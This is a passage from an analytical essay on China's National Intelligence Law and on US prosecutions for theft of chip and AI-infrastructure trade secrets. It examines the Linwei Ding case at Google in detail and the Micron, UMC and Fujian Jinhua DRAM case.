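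Now suppose the officer asks the company for the weights of an American rival's model (the numbers a model learns in training), which the company doesn't have. Whether Article 14 covers this request depends on the meaning of "intelligence work", which the law never defines. Article 2 includes support for major national decisions and for economic and social development, which could easily cover AI. Article 11, on the information that agencies should collect, is about foreign-backed conduct that endangers China's security and interests, and a rival's model weights don't fit that description well. The company's lawyers could also argue that breaking into a foreign network is not "necessary" help and would damage the company's legitimate interests, but they would have no obvious court in which to argue it.

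### A request to an engineer abroad

The officer might instead approach a Chinese citizen who trains models at an AI company in California. Article 7 covers citizens and makes no exception for those living abroad, and Article 10 allows the agencies to work outside China. Huawei's lawyers argued, however, that the law's jurisdiction does not extend to employees outside China. In 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that China asks its companies to obey local laws when they operate abroad, but this was a political assurance that appears in no article of the law.

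Chinese police cannot detain someone in California, so the formal penalties would matter only if the engineer returned to China. Informal penalties might matter sooner, especially to someone with parents there. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, called the question of the law's territorial reach "a red herring" because anyone who refuses the Chinese state will face consequences, "legal or more sinister". Complying could expose the engineer to an American charge of economic espionage.

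Article 7 applies to individuals only if they are Chinese citizens, so it places no duty on an American citizen of Chinese ancestry, and the law is no reason to suspect such a person. Foreigners inside China are less protected, because Article 16 lets intelligence officers question anyone there. A bulletin from the US government's counterintelligence center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws might compel Chinese employees working in China for American companies to assist intelligence work.

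| | Settled by the text | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | State security, police intelligence and military intelligence agencies | Which official has to approve a request |
| Who must help | Every organization and every Chinese citizen | Whether "organization" includes foreign companies and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese ones |
| What they must do | Give necessary help to lawful intelligence work | Whether such work includes taking a foreign company's technology |
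| Where | The agencies may operate abroad | Whether citizens and companies must help them there |
| Cost of refusing | Penalties for obstruction | Whether declining to help is obstruction |
| Remedy | A right to complain and a ban on retaliation | Whether any court can suspend or cancel a request |

### Offense, defense and the Huawei opinion

Tanner's main concern was that the law shifted people's obligations from intelligence "defense" to "offense". The Counterespionage Law of 2014 required organizations to prevent and stop spying against China, while the 2017 law requires them to help China's own agencies gather information. Tanner found that the drafters had softened the law a little since a May 2017 draft by removing "enterprises" from the list of those who must help, leaving the vaguer "organizations". Tanner doubted that this would give companies much relief, since officers could still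 approach their staff as individual citizens.

Gu Bin, a law professor in Beijing, answered that intelligence work under the law "must be defensive in nature". The Diplomat (2019) replied that Gu had in effect conceded the duty to spy and disputed only when it begins. That goes too far, because the law could require people to help catch foreign spies without requiring them to spy themselves. Daum also doubts that the legislature meant Article 7 to require people to gather information actively, and regards Article 11 as the best clue to what intelligence work covers.

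Article 11 supports the defensive reading, but it gives foreign companies limited protection, because a government that regards American chip controls as a threat to its security could treat collecting almost any information about American chips as defensive. The articles on resettlement and on compensation for death or disability suggest that the drafters expected some people who helped intelligence agencies to take serious risks, although an informant against a terrorist group inside China might need the same protection.

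The dispute began to matter commercially when governments considered excluding Huawei from their telephone networks. In May 2018 the company gave American regulators a 37-page opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The firm argued that no Chinese law lets the authorities demand a backdoor, a hidden route into a network, and that Chinese law protects companies' legitimate interests. Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, called the argument about backdoors "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with Chinese intelligence. The National Intelligence Law doesn't mention backdoors, but that proves little because it doesn't list any particular kind of help.

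Huawei told the British Parliament that Clifford Chance, a London law firm, had reviewed Zhong Lun's opinion. Clifford Chance thought the analysis was sound but said it was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reported that the review itself contained a disclaimer, and that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Communist Party secretary. The partner's party post is a reason to read the opinion carefully, but it doesn't show that the legal reasoning is wrong.

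Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, wrote more than ten pages on the Zhong Lun opinion and found it unconvincing. *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* quotes his broader objection that the government has many ways to pressure a company besides prosecution and recognizes no limits to its power. Daum interprets the statute more narrowly than most critics of Huawei, but he thinks companies would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services. If Clarke and Daum are right, repealing the law would leave Chinese companies almost as exposed to government pressure as they are now. The law would then be weak evidence of any new ambition in 2017, because the state could already get companies' help when it wanted it.

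### How American institutions have used the law

In June 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, barred American carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. The commission found no apparent limit in Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law on the kind of help the Chinese government could demand. Because the law does not define "organization", the commission concluded that Chinese agencies could reasonably claim authority over Huawei's American subsidiary also.

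The commission reasoned that even if more benign interpretations of the law were possible, the legal risk supported a finding that Huawei's equipment was a threat. Huawei's own interpretation, it said, could not bind the Chinese government. It also had little confidence in Chinese courts, citing a warning by China's chief justice against "judicial independence". In addition to the law, the commission relied on Huawei's ties to the Chinese government and military and on known weaknesses in its equipment.

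The law came up in *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025), a free-speech challenge to an act of Congress that would ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the act. Citing a House committee report, it accepted that Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist with intelligence work and gives the Chinese government power over the private data the company holds.

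TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get such information. The justices answered that courts owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions about national security. They cited evidence in the record of China's long effort to collect data on Americans, and held that "even if China has not yet leveraged" its relationship with ByteDance, Congress could reasonably infer that it might.

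The decision is therefore good authority for treating Chinese law as a source of risk, but it contains no finding that China had used that law to obtain TikTok's data. The justices relied only on the public record and did not consider the classified evidence the government had filed. They also stressed that the ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

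Both decisions were preventive. A regulator can reasonably exclude a supplier over even a one-in-twenty chance of interference if that interference could disable a national telephone network. But those odds are a poor basis for claiming that the interference had happened or that the Chinese government was planning it.

### What is known about compelled help

In the clearest documented case, which predates the law, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison in 2005 after Yahoo, an American internet company, gave the authorities information about his emails. The state could therefore obtain a foreign company's cooperation without the National Intelligence Law. But the target was a Chinese journalist, and the purpose was political control at home rather than acquiring technology.

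Yuan Yang says such requests for data are routine and found no public example of a company refusing one except by leaving China. An American company could realistically leave, but a company with its headquarters and most of its staff in Hangzhou hardly could. Huawei has said that no government ever asked it to do intelligence work. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) discusses that denial alongside the wording of Article 7.

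No well-documented public case shows an agency using Article 14 to obtain foreign AI technology. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because recipients must keep requests secret and can be detained for revealing them. An officer may also prefer an informal conversation that leaves no record, or may recruit a junior engineer without telling the company's management, a possibility the American commission raised about Huawei. But this secrecy is not evidence that agencies have made such requests.

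### Compulsion in democracies

Democracies also compel companies to help their intelligence services. In the United States, the FBI can use National Security Letters to demand certain customer records without a judge's prior approval, and it can forbid the recipient to discuss the demand. The important difference is that American companies can challenge these demands in court. Tanner noted that companies and foundations had filed many federal lawsuits against the letters and their secrecy clauses. An American executive order also defines and limits what intelligence agencies may do, including their collection of information on Americans, while the Chinese law has no comparable definitions.

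The US government can also demand data stored abroad. When the Justice Department ordered Microsoft to hand over data held in Dublin, the company fought the order and won on appeal. The government then had to persuade Congress, in public, to pass a law requiring companies to turn over data they hold overseas.

According to the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, Britain, Australia and Canada also allow their intelligence services to collect information abroad, but require prior authorization and later reporting to parliament. These safeguards can fail, and secret programs are hard for any parliament to supervise. Still, a company in these countries is more likely than one in China to get an independent body to examine a government demand. This difference makes China's power more dangerous to foreign customers, but it isn't strong evidence of how the Chinese government wants to use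 that power.

### From a power to a purpose

Under the National Intelligence Law, China's intelligence agencies have a standing power to demand help, with vague limits and little independent review. That is a good reason for an American AI company to ask where a supplier stores data and who can access it. The law is much less useful for explaining a particular theft. If an engineer took source code to China in 2022, the law was in force whether a state security officer ordered the theft, a startup paid for it or the engineer acted alone, so its existence is not evidence for one explanation over another.

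The law also applies equally to AI laboratories, noodle manufacturers and shipping companies. A power this general cannot show that China is especially interested in AI, or that it wants to overtake the United States rather than catch up. If an intelligence agency used Article 14 to request a named American model, that would be far better evidence, but it still would not show why the agency wanted the model.

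## The Google engineer's case, from indictment to partial acquittal

The Justice Department alleged that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had stolen designs for the computers that train AI models, and that he had intended the Chinese government to benefit or known that it would. It did not allege that an intelligence agency or any other part of the Chinese state had asked him for anything. In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of both the theft and the intent to benefit the Chinese government or knowledge that it would benefit. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled that no rational jury could have found that intent or knowledge proved, but the theft convictions stand for now.

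### Two startups and 1,255 documents

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most widely used for AI, run efficiently in its data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023.

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, an early-stage company. The emails indicated that Rongshu had offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800), plus an annual bonus and shares. Rongshu planned to develop software that speeds up machine learning on GPUs, so the job would have been similar to his work at Google. Ding spent nearly five months in China from late October 2022 and joined meetings there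 to raise money for Rongshu. On April 17, 2023, the chief executive told potential investors that Ding was the company's technology chief.

By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded and was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build a system for managing large groups of AI chips. He applied on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm with a program for new startups, and on November 20 he agreed to give a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for an investment. Four days later he pitched the company at MiraclePlus's investor conference in Beijing. He then sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with a Google computing platform of ten thousand processor cards and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

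In early December, Google detected new uploads that Ding had made from China. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted all the nonpublic information he held. He resigned on December 26, having already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. On December 29, Google learned of the Beijing pitch, searched his network history and discovered the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

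The indictment does not mention a download that became important at the end of the case. Ding downloaded the stolen secrets from the cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. He must have done so after assuring Google that he had no copies left.

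Figures for how much Ding took differ because they count different things. The indictment refers to more than 1,000 files. The government later put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Only 105 documents were at issue in the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. The "more than two thousand pages" in the U.S. Attorney's press release are probably those 105 documents, since the office says they contained the trade secrets. If so, prosecutors asked the jury to find trade secrets in about one in twelve of the documents Ding copied.

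### What the documents described

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and all seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment concern how Google achieves this. They cover:

- the internal specifications of the four main parts of the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip that Google designed for AI;
- the design, performance and operation of TPUs and of the machines and larger systems that contain them;
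- the software that manages each TPU, connects it with others and divides work among them;
- the machines and systems that Google designs to hold GPUs, which it buys from another company;
- the software that connects GPUs and divides work among them;
- a chip component for the SmartNIC, Google's own network card, which moves large amounts of data quickly between computers;
- the networking software for that card.

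None of the categories covers a trained model or its weights. The documents would have helped someone build an AI data center, but they would still have needed the chips, training data and researchers. At trial, government experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, on which Google had spent more than ten years. A startup would value that shortcut whether it sold to private companies or government ministries.

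The defense spent much of the trial arguing that the documents were not trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that defense lawyer Lora Krsulich told jurors on the first day that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime. The defense said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some documents had no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already revealed some of the information. Prosecutors had said in the indictment that Google limited access to these secrets to employees whose jobs related to them. If the defense was right about how many employees had access, Google's limits were looser than the indictment suggests. But the law requires only reasonable measures, and Google also required confidentiality agreements and recorded employees' file transfers.

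The jury sided with the prosecutors. On June 29, 2026, Chhabria refused to order an acquittal or a new trial but put off deciding whether the government had proved an intent to benefit the Chinese state, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

### Slides, a talent application and a memo

The first indictment, in March 2024, had four counts of theft of trade secrets and no espionage charge, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. In February 2025 a grand jury replaced it with fourteen counts, charging each of the seven categories of trade secrets once as theft and once as economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to connect Ding's plans with the Chinese government, and they offered three kinds of evidence.

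The earliest was a slide presentation that Ding sent to Zhisuan employees on November 17, 2023. Potential investors also received it. It cited China's 2017 national AI plan, which calls for high-performance computing infrastructure, and rules for generative AI from seven government agencies. The presentation quoted an article of those rules that encourages independent innovation in algorithms, chips and supporting software. Prosecutors treated the slides as a sign that Ding meant to serve these policies.

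Investors want to know that a market will grow and that the government won't obstruct it, so a founder in Shanghai has good reason to cite national policy whether he stole his technology or invented it. An American founder might cite the CHIPS Act for the same reason. Almost any Chinese AI startup could have made such slides, so they are little help in determining whether a person was working for the state's goals or hoping to profit from them.

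The second piece of evidence was the application Ding prepared around December 2023 for a talent program in Shanghai. In it he promised that his product would help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Prosecutors told the jury that the Chinese government set up such programs to draw people to China who would contribute to its economic and technological growth. The application is better evidence than the slides because Ding addressed it to a government program and described a benefit to the country. But he was still asking for money, which gave him a reason to exaggerate, and he promised only to help China catch up.

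The application also bears on whether talent programs cause thefts. If they do, we would expect people to join a program, or at least hope to join one, before they steal. Ding prepared his application about a year and a half after he began uploading Google's files. He might have had a program in mind from the beginning, but the application can't show that.

An internal Zhisuan memo of December 14, 2023, came closest to showing actual dealings with the state. According to the indictment, it indicated that the company intended to market itself and provide services to several bodies controlled by the Chinese government, including agencies and universities. At trial, prosecutors argued that Ding meant to benefit two state-controlled entities by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and by collaborating on custom machine learning chips. These plans involved particular customers, and a state body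 that received a supercomputer would plainly benefit. But the memo describes a supplier looking for buyers, and public universities are among the most likely customers for a company that sells computing equipment in China.

### Why the charges went to trial

Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, PYMNTS (2025) reported on June 12, 2025. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that § 1831, the economic espionage statute, doesn't require foreign government sponsorship or coordination, and that the word "espionage" in its title doesn't change the meaning of its text. The Ninth Circuit's comment about sponsored or coordinated activity cannot add a requirement to the statute.

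Chhabria nevertheless doubted that the slides or the talent application showed an intent to benefit the government. At this stage he had to decide only whether the accusations, if true, would amount to the crime. His later acquittal of Ding is consistent with the 2025 order because by then he was judging the evidence.

The trial lasted eleven days. On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts after three hours of deliberation, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. The jurors may have found the case clear, but at less than thirteen minutes a count, they probably did not spend long on what Ding intended in each month of the two years at issue.

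In the Department of Justice announcement the next day, an FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Even the full verdict did not establish this, because prosecutors had not charged Ding with acting as China's agent and did not need to. When the espionage counts were overturned, news reports misstated what prosecutors had failed to prove. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributed the acquittal to a failure to prove that Ding "was working for China". Prosecutors had failed to prove a lesser claim, that he intended or knew that China's government would benefit.

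### The intent had to exist at the time of the theft

Economic espionage requires that the defendant intend or know, at the time of the theft, that it will benefit a foreign government. If someone steals trade secrets to start a company and later seeks a government contract, that doesn't change the purpose of the theft.

Every count against Ding covered a period from early June 2022 to April 17, 2023. The indictment's earliest evidence about the Chinese state, the slide presentation, dates from exactly seven months after that period ended. At trial, prosecutors relied on dealings from as early as September 2023, still more than four months after the period ended.

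The theft counts had no such gap. Theft of trade secrets requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and during the charged period Ding had an offer from Rongshu and was helping it raise money. Those events gave jurors good reason to infer that he had a commercial purpose while he was copying, but little reason to infer a governmental one.

The prosecutors had two answers. At a hearing in June 2026, Assistant US Attorney Casey Boome argued that Ding had one continuing plan, to make Zhisuan succeed by partnering with Chinese state bodies, and that a reasonable jury could find he had conceived it as early as May 2022. People do form plans before they write them down, and the files Ding took were useful for the system that Zhisuan later proposed to build.

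But the dates make this version of the plan hard to believe. In June 2022 Ding was discussing a job at another company. He was still helping that company find investors the following winter, and its chief executive was still presenting him as its technology chief on the last day of the charged period. Prosecutors traced Zhisuan's beginnings only to early 2023. To accept Boome's argument, a juror would have to believe that Ding had planned from the start to found his own company and win state customers for it, even though he first spent months promoting someone else's. Even if he had always wanted his own company, that would not by itself show that he wanted to benefit a government.

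Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to find that Ding had the required intent in the spring of 2023. He said it was very hard to infer that intent in April from what Ding did in September or October. He told prosecutors that they had "never linked" the plan to work with state bodies to the charged thefts.

They also pointed to the download of December 2023. By then Zhisuan was planning to approach public bodies and Ding was applying to the Shanghai program, so the download fell within the same few weeks as the evidence about the state. Chhabria said the theft was complete in April and asked how a download eight months later could be the same crime. Assistant US Attorney Molly Priedeman answered that the uploads and the download were "different means of committing the same crime", with the same secrets, scheme and goal.

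Chhabria also told the prosecutors that they had not argued at trial that Ding stole trade secrets in December. Grant Fondo, one of Ding's lawyers, said the prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" to the jury. The government could not win a conviction for one act and then defend it with evidence of intent from another, because a defendant needs to know which act the government calls the crime to answer the charge, and jurors need to know it to agree on the same one.

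The acquittal may have rested on more than a technicality. Prosecutors could have largely avoided the timing problem by charging the December download as a separate theft, but the acquittal order suggests that Chhabria also thought the evidence from those later months was weak.

### The acquittal

Chhabria issued that order on August 20, 2026. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that the trial had produced no sign of government ties among Ding's Chinese colleagues, or of a plan by Ding to give the secrets to any official. The evidence "merely suggested" that between September and December 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

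Chhabria described the trial as a rare one in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence for one element of the crime, according to *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That description contrasts sharply with the "highly orchestrated" effort that David Shedd had described to Congress two months earlier, but one disorganized theft can't show how China's other efforts are organized.

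Prosecutors could object to the finding about money. Section 1831 covers benefits of any kind, and it applies even if a thief merely knows that a government will benefit. Since buyers usually benefit from what they buy, prosecutors could argue that anyone who plans to sell a state university a supercomputer built from stolen designs knows the university will benefit, even if the seller only wants money. This argument is reasonable given the statute's wording, but accepting it would not by itself restore the convictions, because Zhisuan's plans for state customers came after the charged thefts.

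Accepting it would also make the offense very broad, because almost any engineer who stole technology to sell in China might foresee selling to a public hospital, a state-owned bank or a university.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). For a single theft count, the prison term was about a tenth of the maximum sentence, and the fine was a hundredth of the maximum fine.

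Ding was appealing his theft convictions as of October 19, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors may also appeal his acquittal on the espionage counts, because a higher court could reinstate the jury's verdict without a second trial. When Chhabria ruled, the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal.

### Whether Ding's country mattered

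At a hearing in April 2025, long before the trial, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. Law360's *USA v. Ding* also reports that he indicated he was unlikely to dismiss the espionage charges. He did not find that the government had discriminated.

The remark could apply to the decision to prosecute Ding at all or to the decision to add espionage counts. An engineer who copied more than a thousand confidential files while secretly running a rival company would be an obvious target for prosecution wherever the company was. Google would have wanted action, and the theft evidence was strong. China more plausibly made the difference in the espionage counts, since slides about national policy and a plan to sell to universities might not have attracted much attention if the company had been in Toronto.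 A prosecutor could answer that China's record of economic espionage justifies a closer look. It may, but prosecutors still needed evidence about Ding himself.

Ding's lawyers raised the question of ethnicity again when they sought to overturn the verdict, arguing that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. American lawyers can remove some potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of race. Chhabria rejected the claim in June 2026 (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). His decision concerned jury selection, so it does not resolve his earlier suspicion about why the government brought the case.

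### Sanctions after the acquittal

On October 19, 2026, sixty days after the acquittal, the State Department announced sanctions on Zhisuan and four MiraclePlus entities. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the department's reasons were that Ding had founded Zhisuan, promoted its ability to replicate Google's infrastructure for use in China, and cited his experience with Google's internal technology when he applied to MiraclePlus, which then gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. A spokesman called trade-secret theft "a serious threat to US economic, foreign policy, and national security interests". None of these reasons depends on the involvement of a Chinese official.

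The penalties are severe for an investment firm. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the entry for one of the MiraclePlus funds. The sanctions block all the fund's property under American jurisdiction, prohibit all transactions with it except the import of goods, and restrict loans from American banks. Beijing said it strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

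The State Department acted under U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which requires the president to identify and penalize foreigners involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023), the foreigner must have knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft, or given it significant support. The theft must also have contributed to a significant threat to American security, foreign policy or economic health, or be reasonably likely to cause one. Officials don't have to prove this to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

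| Decision | Who made it | What it required | Link to the Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft verdicts, January 2026 | Twelve jurors | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt | Not required |
| Espionage verdicts, January 2026 | The same jurors | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt | Intent or knowledge that the government would benefit |
| Acquittal on the espionage counts, August 2026 | The judge | That no rational jury could have found the charge proved | Evidence insufficient |
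| Sanctions, October 2026 | The State Department | An official finding of involvement in, benefit from or support for a significant theft | Not required |

The act can apply to a purely private theft anywhere outside the United States, so the sanctions neither contradict the acquittal nor support the espionage case. The government first used the act in February 2026, against the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk and two companies for brokering secrets stolen from an American firm, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

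MiraclePlus's affiliate agreed to invest in November 2023, seven months after the last theft that prosecutors had charged, so MiraclePlus may have benefited from the thefts without encouraging them or knowing about them. But an investor should ask how a founder who boasts that he can replicate Google's system plans to do it. MiraclePlus may have asked too few questions, but the public reasons for the sanctions do not show that it knew Ding had taken documents.

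### What the case establishes about intent

Ding's own intent is the best established. Subject to the appeal, he knowingly took Google's trade secrets for the economic benefit of someone other than Google. By late 2023 he also hoped to earn money from Chinese state customers and get support from a government program. The evidence for a commercial motive is much stronger than for a patriotic one, since he negotiated a salary, raised capital and sold part of his company, though these later hopes are compatible with patriotism.

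The companies' intentions are less clear. Zhisuan wanted to reproduce Google's technology, but Ding founded and ran it, so its documents are mostly further evidence about him. Rongshu wanted to hire an engineer with his skills, and companies often recruit Google engineers for their experience. The emails described in the indictment contain a job offer but no request for files, and Ding had started copying files before the first email. MiraclePlus wanted a share of a promising startup.

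The case shows that Chinese public policy made a business like Ding's more attractive. The national AI plan gave him something to show investors, Shanghai offered a program to apply to, and public bodies were possible customers. But we already knew from published documents that China wanted its own AI computing industry. Prosecutors did not show that any official requested the technology, paid for it, or received it knowing where it came from.

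That absence is some evidence that no official was directing Ding. The FBI seized his devices and searched his cloud accounts, and he was incautious enough to advertise his knowledge of Google's system to investors in Beijing. If an official had been directing him, a message or payment would probably have turned up. A trained agent might have left no trace, so the same absence would be weaker evidence in a case against a professional spy.

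The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the engineer was trying to get rich in a subsidized industry. The espionage counts also fit one version of the complaint that prosecutors inflate cases, in which the government catches a real thief and then claims more about a foreign state than it can prove.

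## Chip trade-secret cases and who received the technology

Prosecutors could connect Linwei Ding with the Chinese state only through some slides, a talent-program application and a memo about hoped-for customers. The connection is much clearer in some other cases, because Chinese governments owned or funded the company that was to receive the technology. But the Justice Department has taken two Chinese state-owned companies to trial for economic espionage and won a conviction in neither case.

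Most of the chip cases concern dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which holds the data that a phone or computer is working on. A rival can buy a finished memory chip and study its layout, but it learns much less from the chip about how to make millions cheaply and with few defects. That knowledge is in process documents and engineers' heads, so a company that wants it usually tries to hire the engineers.

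### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

In the mid-2010s, China's electronics manufacturers bought their DRAM from abroad, mainly from companies in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. The central government had made DRAM a national economic priority for that reason, according to the indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation* (2018). Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit, founded in February 2016, existed only to design and make DRAM, but it had no DRAM technology. The Chinese state funded it, and its two main shareholders were state-owned companies.

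Jinhua made an agreement with United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese company that made logic chips, which process data, for other companies. UMC would develop a 32-nanometer DRAM process. (The number roughly indicates the size of a chip's features, and smaller is more advanced.) Jinhua would pay for the equipment and for UMC's progress, then mass-produce the chips. The companies would own the technology jointly. Taiwan's economics ministry approved the agreement in April 2016.

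UMC had no advanced DRAM technology either, but it had hired Stephen Chen. Until July 2015, Chen had run the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the only American DRAM manufacturer. He helped negotiate the agreement with Jinhua and recruited former colleagues, including J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang. Prosecutors alleged that Ho and Wang both brought Micron's secrets with them. Wang allegedly took more than 900 files, then told Micron he was leaving to work in his family's business.

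The files included a 233-page description of Micron's full process for making 25-nanometer DRAM, and similar documents for the next two generations. Others listed the settings for making each type of transistor and the required distances between parts of the chip. Prosecutors valued the secrets at between $400 million and $8.75 billion, partly by estimating the research costs that UMC and Jinhua had avoided. It is hard to tell from such a wide range what the documents were worth to a new company that still had to build a working factory.

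In October 2016 the two companies held a recruiting fair in northern California, and Chinese officials came to show their support. According to the indictment, Chen announced at the fair that UMC had transferred its DRAM technology to Jinhua. The mayors of Jinjiang and Quanzhou, two cities in Fujian, then joined visits to three American chip-equipment makers. Their involvement is good evidence that local officials wanted the project to succeed, but much weaker evidence that they knew about Micron's files, since officials who knew they were promoting stolen technology would have had reason to avoid a public event in the victim's home country.

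Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in February 2017. That month Chen became president of Jinhua.

The American case followed in 2018, when prosecutors charged Jinhua, UMC and the three engineers with conspiring to commit economic espionage, conspiring to steal trade secrets, and receiving stolen secrets for the benefit of the Chinese state, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, And Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018). The South China Morning Post reported that it was the first case filed under the China Initiative.

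The Commerce Department did more immediate damage by adding Jinhua to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Jinhua's $6 billion plant was within months of full-scale production, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*. Jinhua could no longer buy American chipmaking equipment, and American and European suppliers and engineers left. The government stopped the project more than five years before a court ruled on the criminal charges against Jinhua.

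In a 2019 speech to the United Nations, before the court had ruled, President Trump also said that a Chinese state company had allegedly stolen Micron's designs "to advance the Chinese government's five-year economic plan", according to Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). He included the word "allegedly", but he still attributed the theft to a national purpose that prosecutors had not yet proved.

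### UMC's plea and Jinhua's acquittal

UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret (UMC, 2020). It agreed to pay a $60 million fine and help prosecute Jinhua, and the government dropped the espionage and conspiracy charges against UMC.

The facts UMC admitted, summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft*, leave little doubt that a theft took place. UMC's technology staff found Micron's material on Ho's work computer. Chen then approved two laptops not connected to the company network, so employees could keep reading Micron's files without the technology staff noticing. Wang used one of the files to adjust the design rules for UMC's memory. During the 2017 search, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, storage drives and a laptop.

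Micron had also sued both companies. In December 2023 Micron and Jinhua agreed to drop all claims against each other. Micron had strong commercial reasons to improve relations with China. The Chinese government had barred Micron's chips from "critical infrastructure" that May, and the company was promising to invest another 4.3 billion yuan in its packaging plant there. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of what either company believed about the theft.

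In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua on every count after a criminal trial without a jury. She concluded that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. She ruled orally, and her one-page order did not explain her reasons in detail.

Jinhua's state funding supported only part of the espionage charge. A company that the Chinese government owns and funds is very probably a foreign instrumentality under the statute, so anyone who steals secrets to help it intends, in the legal sense, to benefit the Chinese state. But to convict Jinhua itself, prosecutors also had to prove that it joined the conspiracy or received secrets it knew were stolen.

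Almost everything UMC admitted to happened inside UMC. The laptops, the design rules and the hidden devices belonged to UMC, and Chen worked there until he moved to Jinhua in the month of the search. If Jinhua's other managers thought UMC's engineers had developed the process themselves, then Jinhua had unknowingly bought stolen technology and had not committed the crime. The three engineers might have been able to say what Jinhua knew, but they never appeared in the American court, and the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China.

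Jinhua had reasons to be suspicious. It was paying a company that had never made advanced DRAM to develop it quickly, under a man who had just left Micron. But it had signed a public contract with a large, listed company, and a foreign government had approved the deal. Buying technology this way is common and usually legal.

The plea also left UMC's own intent undecided. Jeffrey Rosen, then deputy attorney general, said UMC stole the secrets "to enable China to achieve a strategic priority", which he identified as self-sufficiency in computer memory. UMC knew who its customer was. But the charge it admitted did not require intent to benefit China, and UMC had an obvious motive of its own, since it expected to be paid for the technology and to own half of it.

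### A white pigment and the same gap

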